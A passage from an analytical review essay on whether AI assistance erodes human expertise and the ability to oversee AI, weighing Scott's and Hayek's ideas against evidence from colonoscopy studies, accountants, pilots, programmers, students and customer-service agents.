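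The second condition is the planners' faith in scientific design, which Scott calls high modernism and distinguishes from the practice of science. Some of the enthusiasm for AI resembles it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a conversation between one of its writers and a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. Asked whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security, the person said it wouldn't matter because artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at practically any mental task, would arrive in 2026. This is one conversation with an unnamed person, and a hospital can buy software for reading scans without sharing that belief. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, doubts that AI development is driven by a wish to improve the human condition and thinks it is driven by the need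 to keep capitalism going. Even if so, AI could still fit Scott's description, since he held that high modernism also served its believers' interests.

Of the conditions behind those schemes, the one AI adoption most often lacks is an authoritarian state. Most people who use AI have chosen to, although some employers require it and governments can too. The Knight essay mentions a senior US defence official who wants Pentagon staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Unlike a Soviet peasant, though, an employee of a company or ministry can resign.

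Power can also move to the centre without coercion. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) start from the idea that local managers keep control over decisions partly because they know things that headquarters cannot obtain. If AI codifies that knowledge, headquarters can obtain it and process far more of it. They therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, Goldfarb agrees that centralization is a possibility worth highlighting. If local managers lose authority, they will also get less practice at making decisions.

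Voluntary adoption prevents the worst harm in Scott's cases, which came from soldiers, burned houses and confiscated grain, but people can still lose a skill. By Scott's account, his Malaysian neighbour would have swapped the ant method for a cheap pesticide without being forced.

The last condition, a weak civil society, does not hold in most countries where professionals use AI. Doctors and lawyers there have professional bodies, courts and often unions. Farrell and colleagues note that earlier information technologies led to institutions that restrained them, such as editors and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banks. People had to campaign for these restraints over long periods.

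A campaign needs a grievance that people can describe, which may be difficult with AI assistance. The Knight essay describes how grain dealers in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could trust its quality. The owners of the grain elevators mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to lift the whole batch into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was cheating them. Someone whose own judgement is slowly getting worse is in an even weaker position, because they may not feel that they have lost anything.

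AI adoption in a democracy therefore rarely meets all four conditions, and Scott's theory does not predict a catastrophe like collectivization. But he wrote the conditions to explain catastrophes, and Germany's spruce declined even though German forestry met them only in part. A gradual loss may require only that an organisation simplifies the work and profits from doing so.

### What a language model can keep that a planner threw away

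AI differs most from the old schemes in how much local detail the centre can handle. A language model could read ten thousand descriptions like "farm of two cows" as written and pick out the farms where a family might not get through a bad winter.

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) makes the hopeful case in general terms. It uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's contrast between thin description, which records a fact or number without its setting, and thick description, which includes the setting that gives it meaning. For example, a hospital can easily report a patient's length of stay, but that figure leaves out what the patient needs to be well enough to do. Large organisations have relied on thin descriptions because they could collect and compare them easily, while thick ones needed a trained person to write and interpret each one. Language models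 can do some of that work, so they might make context legible on a large scale without first forcing everything into standard categories.

The most concrete proposal from Kommers and colleagues builds on a social science method called qualitative coding. A researcher looking for signs of distress in social media posts writes a description of those signs, such as how people punctuate when they are enraged, and then scores each post from 0 to 3. Writing a good description takes expertise, and each study needs a new one. Under the proposal, a model could write a suitable description for each new situation and apply it, while professional human coders score a sample of the same material as a check.

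This proposal has not been tested in a trial. It also ends in a number from 0 to 3, and a busy manager may look only at the number. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that such a system could be presented as escaping standardization while only making it harder to notice. The check also depends on human coders who can still do the work unaided.

The gain could be large inside organisations. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the hypothetical example of papers in a Nebraska field office that would be valuable if combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. Once all of this is machine-readable, a language model can help to combine it, which eases the problem that Hayek thought no central office could solve. Models are also good at translating between departments' vocabularies. The US armed services use terms so differently that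 the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise them. But according to the essay, some of these differences in language reflect differences in how each service operates, and a smooth translation can hide them until an operation is under way.

This solves only part of Hayek's problem. His shipper knew which steamer had empty space this week. A model can use that fact only after a person or a sensor has recorded it, and somebody has to be in the port and know that it is worth recording. People may also prefer not to share what they know. Russian villages hid land from the tax collector, and Chinese provincial officials have manipulated growth figures because their promotions depended on them. The Knight essay predicts that these officials will plant favourable documents for the model to read if their superiors turn to AI-written assessments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that centralization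 can also weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills. A manager has less reason to spend years getting to know a district if headquarters will own the resulting knowledge.

A different doubt concerns rare cases. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in unusual or new ones, because developers train them to do well on average. The Knight essay applies this to public comments on government proposals, where a model can group thousands of similar letters but may miss the one that describes a problem nobody had thought of. It adds that a human official may understand a policy better after meeting a strange case, while an algorithm applies its existing boundary and may be wrong with high confidence.

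That contrast was drawn for fixed classifiers and fits present language models less well. A user can tell a model about an odd circumstance and ask it to reconsider. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score, such as programming and mathematics, and in those areas a model can become good at problems that appear in no text. The doubt remains serious for work that a computer cannot score, where the user has to realise that a case is odd before mentioning it, which was the lawyer's difficulty with the missing clause.

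Tacit knowledge poses a further problem because nobody can type it in, though models may learn it from examples. Brynjolfsson and several colleagues studied how more than 5,000 customer-support staff at a large software provider used an AI chat tool. The Bulwark's *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace* cites their study as a sign that AI could help pass on soft skills that are very hard to explain. Collins and Budding disagree about whether what a model learns this way counts as tacit knowledge. A customer only needs the suggested reply to be what a good agent would have said, but for oversight it matters more that the tool can have the skill whether or not its user ever acquires it.

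### Knowledge that may not survive being written down

Some practical knowledge may be beyond any system that works from records. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) distinguishes "operational" from "constitutive" metis. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, such as knowing how one company's database behaves under a heavy load. It takes time to gain, but AI can gradually learn it, and standard equipment makes it less necessary, just as dredging a shipping channel reduces what the local pilot has to know. Constitutive metis is knowledge that is destroyed when it is formalized.

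Li's example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer, whose family is divided about how hard to fight the disease. The doctor has to work out what the patient means by quality of life, and whether a daughter who demands aggressive treatment is expressing the patient's wishes or her own grief. In Li's view, the answers only take shape during the conversation, and the doctor's questions help shape them. Unlike a harbour's channels, which are unaffected by a pilot learning them, a patient's wishes may change when the patient feels understood.

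Li names five features that make a computer task hard to automate: irreversible consequences, reliance on relationships between people, rules whose meaning is open to dispute, opponents who adapt, and the need for a particular person to answer for the result. Li thinks these are permanent features of human institutions that better models will not remove. More data can fill in missing information but can't settle a disagreement about what the information means.

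The distinction is useful, but Li's examples only partly support it. Financial markets react to the models that traders apply to them, much as a patient reacts to a doctor, but Li reports that algorithms account for roughly 60 to 70 per cent of US share trading by volume. Li would answer that such trading can break down badly, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when about a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes. Even so, machines can evidently sometimes handle a subject that changes when someone models it.

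IBM's Watson for Oncology is another example. Doctors at some cancer centres rejected its recommendations in up to half of cases. Li explains that Watson did not account for patients' other illnesses, the local supply of drugs, cultural preferences or insurance. These are mostly local facts, and a doctor could now type them into a language model. Watson failed because it lacked information that somebody could have written down, so it is poor evidence that some knowledge is lost when written down.

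Li's point about responsibility is stronger, but it is not about knowledge. A person must sign even a simple tax return under penalty of perjury. Society may have good reasons to require a human signature, but the signature does not prove that the signer could have found a mistake. An organisation could keep an accountable person in every role that Li lists and still lose the ability to check its AI.

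If Li is right, the knowledge most exposed to AI is operational. People will still have difficult conversations with patients' families, so they will keep practising that skill. But they may stop learning the habits of a particular database, court or kind of contract because a model has learned them. An organisation may manage without this knowledge while the model works but need it again if the model fails, just as a port can manage with less skilled pilots until its dredged channel silts up.

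### A mechanism to look for

Scott's planners usually discarded local knowledge and ran their forests and farms without it. With AI, a company may still have the knowledge in its model after its staff have lost it. That is much better for getting the work done, and it is a good reason to expect fewer failures than in the old schemes. It helps oversight less, because a person who has to ask the model what a sound contract looks like can't use the answer as an independent check on the model.

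Scott describes a mechanism that carries over to AI assistance, in which early results look good because the new arrangement is using up a reserve that nobody measures. In the German forests the reserve was the soil. With AI it would be the skill of people who learned their trade before the tools arrived. A law firm's figures for contracts, hours and complaints may all improve every year while fewer of its lawyers could spot a missing clause. A lawyer who qualified at 25 in 2022 could still be reviewing drafts in the 2060s, so this reserve might last for decades, unless skills fade from disuse long before people retire.

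We can't learn from the comparison whether the reserve is running down. With both vaccination and spruce planting, results improved at first and people abandoned an earlier practice, so an observer in the early years could not have told the two apart by those signs. The foresters had no good way to test what was happening in the soil, but an employer can test people's skill by switching off the AI for an afternoon and seeing how well they do without it.

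## Do practised experts lose skill when AI does part of their work?

Some clinics switch AI off on certain days, so researchers can measure how well doctors do without it. The best evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a growth. Finding a small, flat adenoma on a folded surface takes training, and doctors can't fully explain how they do it.

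Researchers usually measure this skill by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. But nobody knows how many adenomas a patient had, so the rate can't show what a doctor missed in a particular case. It also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study described next, doctors found an adenoma in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones. A doctor's rate will therefore tend to fall if they start seeing younger patients, even if their skill hasn't changed.

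### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres installed AI detection software in late 2021. After installation, the software ran only on some dates. The comparison leaves out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation, when doctors were getting used to the tool.

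The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small or large. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower than before.

All 19 doctors in the Polish study had completed their training and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience and a minimum of eight. Budzyń and Romańczyk stressed this in an interview carried by The Hospitalist, and their paper lists the lack of less experienced doctors as a limitation. The study is therefore about deskilling and has no bearing on never-skilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a later Japanese study, places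 the Polish decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but the Polish paper reports no such pattern.

If the fall is real, it also affects how to read earlier trials of the software. In the months after installation, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of procedures with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. The same doctors had reached 28.4 per cent unaided a few months earlier, but anyone who saw only the two later figures would conclude that the tool helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had already been using the tool.

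### Were the later patients different?

The same figures also suggest another explanation, that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In a randomised trial, this device raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms, which would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4 to about 34 per cent. They reached only 25.3 per cent with the device running. If the later patients had as many adenomas as the earlier ones, the doctors must have become considerably worse both with and without the device.

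There is good reason to suspect that a change in the patients contributed to the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Among patients examined without AI, the median age fell from 62 to 59 and the proportion of men rose. Budzyń and colleagues point out that having more men should have raised detection, because men tend to have more adenomas. But their adjustment for age used only two bands, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remained.

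The study also included only 19 doctors. On average, each did about 42 unassisted procedures before installation and 34 after it, too few to judge any one doctor. Much of the fall came from the five women, whose detection rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could easily be chance. Detection also fell furthest at the two centres where it started highest. Regression to the mean could explain this, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. It explains less well why detection fell at all four centres.

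Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop just short of statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and doctors found six cancers before installation and eight after. These figures are somewhat reassuring about serious disease, but advanced growths are so rare that a study of this size could miss a moderate decline. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether doctors were looking less carefully or just for less time.

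Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori later described the study as a way to generate hypotheses, in a reply to letters about it, and its findings deserve about that much weight.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Their hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it from January 2021 to December 2023. To make the groups comparable, the researchers paired patients with similar recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

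The researchers tracked performance with a running score that rises or falls after each procedure, depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. When the score is plotted, a lasting change in skill appears as a change in slope. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the software arrived kept improving in the rooms without AI. Those who had been below 25 per cent showed no significant improvement or decline there.

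The study took place at a single hospital, and the research team included developers of the software, as the editorial acknowledges. The researchers excluded about 70 per cent of the 18,962 patients who had a colonoscopy, including everyone examined by a novice. Every doctor had access to the tool, so the study could not compare them with doctors who never used it. Strong detectors might have improved over three years through ordinary practice, perhaps by more than they did, so the tool could have weakened their skill even though they improved overall.

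Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different problem with the Japanese study, in which doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths, so that a doctor's detection rate goes up while they miss more of what matters. The Japanese team answer in their *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, a size a doctor would hardly need software to see. They think the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed in some unrecorded way. This is plausible, but it would mean that the matching was imperfect. That problem affects the finding of no decline less, because that finding rests on the trend within the rooms without AI.

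### What happened in Norway after the software was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether any loss lasts. The trial followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

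The team counted procedures in which the doctor found any growth of at least five millimetres, which they could do without a laboratory confirming what the growth was. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. None of these differences was statistically significant. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors found more while the software was on, but had no clear gain or loss afterwards.

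Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A temporary lapse would appear among the Polish doctors but fade among the Norwegian ones.

The Japanese results don't easily fit this explanation, because those doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Perhaps doctors lapse in the first few months and then adjust, and a three-year trend could hide that early lapse. Or perhaps the Polish decline mainly reflected a change in patients.

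The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors each did only about 180 procedures with the software, and it didn't improve their results. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing and its false alarms tiring. People who get little help from a tool may never rely on it enough to lose skill.

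This evidence does not show that a few months of AI-assisted colonoscopy causes lasting damage to an experienced doctor's skill. Whether ten years would do so is unknown, because no colonoscopy study has run that long.

### Accountants who lost their software

Older automation has a longer history. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants whose software handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. It tracked how much value each asset lost over time and produced the reports needed for tax and other purposes. The software followed fixed rules and involved no AI. The accountants had used it for more than a decade, and when it was withdrawn they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

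UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes how the company learned of the problem from a client, who found errors in reports the accountants had prepared by hand. Nobody on the team knew enough to correct them, so the company had to pay the software's provider to do it, and the accountants had to relearn the work.

This is a case study of one company, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some of those working there ten years later may never have learned to do the work by hand. But a brief lapse in attention does not easily explain the episode, because the accountants had every reason to try hard once the software was gone and still could not do the job.

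In a follow-up paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how skill can erode gradually. As people rely more on automation, they and their managers become complacent. They pay less attention to what the task involves, do less to maintain their competence, and check results less carefully. Each of these reduces skill, and workers and managers may not notice.

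Staff in a radiation-oncology department gave a similar account of an AI tool that plans treatment. According to *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), the tool let them treat more patients, with slightly better plans, but one doctor worried that they were "slowly giving up the art of what we do". People's impressions of their own skill are weaker evidence than a test, but these show that some experts anticipate the loss, whereas the accountants apparently did not.

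### Pilots' hands and pilots' reasoning

Airline pilots are easier to test because a simulator can give each of them the same flight. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the flying was automated. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

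Even a well-learned physical skill seems to become less precise without use. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land far more often, did better than long-haul pilots. The two groups fly different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

The result on reasoning is more worrying for oversight. A pilot who can hold the aircraft steady but doesn't notice that an instrument has failed may fly in the wrong direction. Similarly, the lawyer reviewing AI drafts might still write a good clause when asked but no longer notice when one is missing.

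Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about during the flight. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the reasoning tasks. This is only a correlation among 16 pilots, and less able pilots may daydream more. But it could mean that pilots maintain their reasoning skills by following what the automation does, even when they aren't touching the controls.

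### Disuse, attention or motivation?

An expert may do worse without AI for at least three reasons, which lead to different predictions. The skill may have weakened through disuse. The expert may still have the skill but be in the habit of waiting for the software to point things out. Or the expert may be making less effort, perhaps because unaided work now seems less important.

| Explanation | If the tool is removed for good | If the expert knows it is a test |
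|---|---|---|
| Disuse | Performance recovers only with practice | Extra effort helps little |
| Lower attention | Performance recovers as old habits of searching return | A reminder to search systematically helps |
| Lower motivation | Performance recovers quickly | Extra effort closes most of the gap |

Disuse is a poor explanation for what happened in Poland, because the doctors had hardly stopped practising. They still did 648 colonoscopies without AI, compared with 795 before. They also had decades of experience, and only about three months had passed.

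Attention is a more plausible explanation. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when detection software was on. They infer that doctors had begun looking for the software's markings instead of for growths. But the experiment measured doctors while they were using the tool, so it does not show that the narrower gaze continued after they stopped. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the fall to doctors becoming less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without AI, but their study did not measure any of these.

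Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, interpret the result more favourably, as "skill reallocation". With software flagging growths, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They see no harm in this as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. If they are right, a test of unaided detection measures only the skill doctors have been giving up, not any they have gained.

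Over several years, inattention may turn into a loss of skill, because an accountant who stops paying attention to how the software calculates depreciation also stops practising the calculation. Loss of confidence can speed this up. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence, prefer the automation, and then fly by hand even less. It also cites a study in which people's spatial memory declined over three years in proportion to how much they used satellite navigation. The heavy users had not started with a poorer sense of direction, which makes it more likely that the use caused the decline.

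A trial could separate the three causes by randomly assigning experienced doctors to a year with or without the AI software, then testing everyone on the same recorded cases, so that changes in patients couldn't affect the results. Researchers would track eye movements and inspection time, offer some doctors a reward for accuracy, and repeat the test a few weeks after removing the software. If the doctors who had used it did worse even with a reward, and were still behind weeks later, disuse would be the likely cause.

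### Why fairly reliable AI may be the most dangerous kind

How much attention people pay depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor explain a model from *Use it or Slowly Lose it*, their working paper with James Siderius. In the model, workers choose whether to check the AI's output. They stay alert if the AI is predictably bad, and if it is perfect, they can stop checking and nothing goes wrong. Problems arise when the AI is right often enough that people stop checking but wrong often enough that checking matters.

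The underlying problem is that an employee bears only part of the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a missed error costs a law firm $10,000, that checking a draft takes $100 worth of effort, and that a check always finds the error. The firm gains from checking whenever more than 1 per cent of drafts contain an error. But if a missed error costs the lawyer only $500, checking is worthwhile for the lawyer only when more than 20 per cent of drafts contain one. Between 1 and 20 per cent, the lawyer has a reason to skip checks that the firm would want.

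Loss of skill makes this worse. If the lawyer gets out of practice and catches only half of the errors when checking, checking becomes half as worthwhile, and the lawyer's threshold rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Even if the AI later became much less reliable, the lawyer might not start checking again.

The firm can respond by giving employees a bigger stake in the result, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. In the same example, a lawyer who faces errors in 20 per cent of drafts will check if each missed error costs them $500. If the error rate drops to 2 per cent, each missed error would have to cost them $5,000. Shumsky says that better AI can therefore reduce a firm's profits in this middle range. He and Taylor also find that making lost skills easier to relearn can backfire, because people become less vigilant if they think they can catch up later.

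"Most dangerous" here refers to the harm from losing skill, not the amount of skill lost. A perfect AI would probably erode skill the most, since nobody would have reason to check it, but in the model this loss is nearly harmless because there are no errors left to catch. That reasoning holds only if people know how reliable the AI is. If a missing clause goes unnoticed for years, the firm will overestimate its AI and let its lawyers' skill decline too soon. Taylor also doubts that better AI will end the problem, because people keep giving it harder work, which it again gets right only some of the time.

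The model assumes that skill at complex tasks decays faster than skill at simple ones. Taylor's example is that people remember how to ride a bicycle but forget how to prove theorems. In the model, a firm doing complex work often ends up with either mostly non-experts who depend on the AI or highly skilled experts who stay fully engaged. The pilots' results lend some support to the assumption about decay, since their reasoning suffered more than their control of the aircraft. The Norwegian doctors, who gained little from their software and kept their skill, fit the prediction that people stay engaged when they don't trust a tool. A proper test would give similar experts tools of different reliability and then measure how well they work alone.

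## Do people who learn a trade with AI become able to do it alone?

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find growths before they used detection software. Many people now entering a trade have AI help from their first day, so nobody can measure how well they worked before they used it. Researchers give AI to some learners and not to others, then take it away and test everyone. In most of these experiments, learners who could get answers from the AI did worse alone than learners who could not. The main contrary evidence comes from a software company's customer-service staff, who seem to have kept part of what they learned from the AI.

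### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers, run through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. The participants did two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before, for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had a chat assistant built on the model GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked, and everyone could search the web. Participants had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

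The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned this skill by making mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, and the typical AI user only one. Some errors forced people to work out how Trio handles operations that run at the same time, which the quiz then asked about. The breakdown by type of question is only suggestive, because each group had just 26 people and Shen and Tamkin had not planned it in advance.

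Anthropic's summary of the trial describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been writing code for at least seven years. The trial therefore mainly shows how experienced programmers learn something new.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly all of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
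|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI check code or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

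The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. The 86 per cent comes from two people, so it is weak evidence that AI can improve learning. Anthropic does not claim that these habits caused the scores. Someone who was already struggling may have asked the AI to fix one error after another, and a more curious programmer may have asked better questions and also remembered more.

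Mental effort seems to have mattered more than typing. The nine people who pasted the AI's code into their files and the nine who retyped it by hand had similar quiz scores. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that the retyping hides how much time AI can save, since the other AI users were about 25 per cent faster than the group without it. He adds that people who work faster complete more tasks, and so may learn more overall even if they learn less from each one. A programmer who learns 75 per cent as much per task would learn the same amount overall by completing a third more tasks. But if people learn to find errors mainly by running into them, someone who meets a third as many errors per task would need to complete three times as many tasks to learn that skill equally well.

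Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model. A better one would probably have saved more time, but it would also have left its users with fewer errors to fix. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, though they did not test any.

### A chatbot and a tutor in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the classroom experiments, which took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty maths classes. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then took an exam without notes or computers. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutor that used the same model but gave hints instead of answers.

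On practice problems, students without AI averaged 28 marks out of 100. Students with the chatbot averaged about 42, which was 48 per cent higher, and those with the tutor averaged about 65, which was 127 per cent higher. In the exam, students without AI averaged 32. The chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower, at about 27, while the tutor group did about as well as students without AI. A school that looked only at practice marks would have concluded that both tools worked very well.

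Students seem to have copied the chatbot's answers without reading them closely, rather than learned its mistakes. The chatbot was right only about half the time, so students who absorbed its faulty reasoning should have done especially badly on exam questions similar to the practice problems it got wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, found no evidence of this. Students were also no better at catching the chatbot's arithmetic errors than its reasoning errors, although they knew arithmetic well. If they were copying, a modern chatbot that is nearly always right would raise practice scores further without helping students learn.

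Unlike the chatbot, the tutor gave hints, and its instructions included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The experiment therefore can't show whether the hints alone protected the students. Students who used the tutor also learned no more than they would have from ordinary practice, even though their practice scores more than doubled.

Students misjudged how much they had learned. The chatbot group did not think they had learned less than the others, and the tutor group thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. People who don't realize they have failed to learn something are unlikely to ask for more practice.

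### Help that is always one click away

A chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of letting learners ask for answers. *Currently reading Poulidis et al.* (Glessmer, 2026) describes the participants as 216 chess-club members, about half of them 18 or younger, who trained online for 12 weeks. According to the project's *Research platform overview*, everyone played against a computer opponent matched to their level and received automatic tips at critical moments. One group could also ask the program for the best move. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this group improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the group without that option.

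Unlike the Turkish students, these players knew they were relying on the AI too much. They still asked for more help as the weeks went by, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Advising people to practise unaided may do little if an answer is always available.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask for simulated AI help. Participants asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. The second finding is a correlation and doesn't show that asking for help caused the worse performance, because people who find puzzles difficult have more reason to ask.

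Learners may also lose some willingness to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After working with AI, participants did worse alone and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people who get instant answers come to expect them, and so get less experience of working through a problem. A loss of persistence would be especially harmful in checking AI, because a reviewer often has to keep looking when nothing seems wrong.

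Not every experiment finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse after losing it, and those with less education did slightly better than similar people who had never had it. But the follow-up came immediately afterwards and did not include a new task requiring the same skills, so the paper calls the gains "carry over" rather than learning.

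### Essays and brain activity

Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) often comes up in this debate, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments above. In their comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) report that 54 people wrote essays while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tools. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

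Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Those who later wrote unaided did not fully catch up. The researchers called this lingering deficit "cognitive debt".

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a reliable study of this design would need about 159 people. They also found contradictions in the paper, whose results section describes one group as better at quoting while its discussion section describes the other group as better. The search-engine group quoted about as accurately as people with no tools, so handing over part of the work did not always weaken memory. Quoting is also a poor test of writing skill, because someone who lets ChatGPT write a sentence will probably struggle to recite it whether or not they have become a worse writer. Stanković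 and colleagues think the results may reflect how much attention people paid during the task.

### Customer-service staff when the tool goes down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the full account of the customer-support study mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence that workers can learn from AI. The study covers 5,172 agents, some of whom received a tool that suggested replies during customer chats, which they could edit or ignore. The tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

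This could mean only that people are "borrowing skills from the AI", as the information scientist Kevin Crowston put it, quoted by Lenharo. To find out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and left agents without suggestions to follow. When an outage came one month after agents got the tool, they handled chats only a little faster than they had before they got it, but when it came after three months, they were clearly faster.

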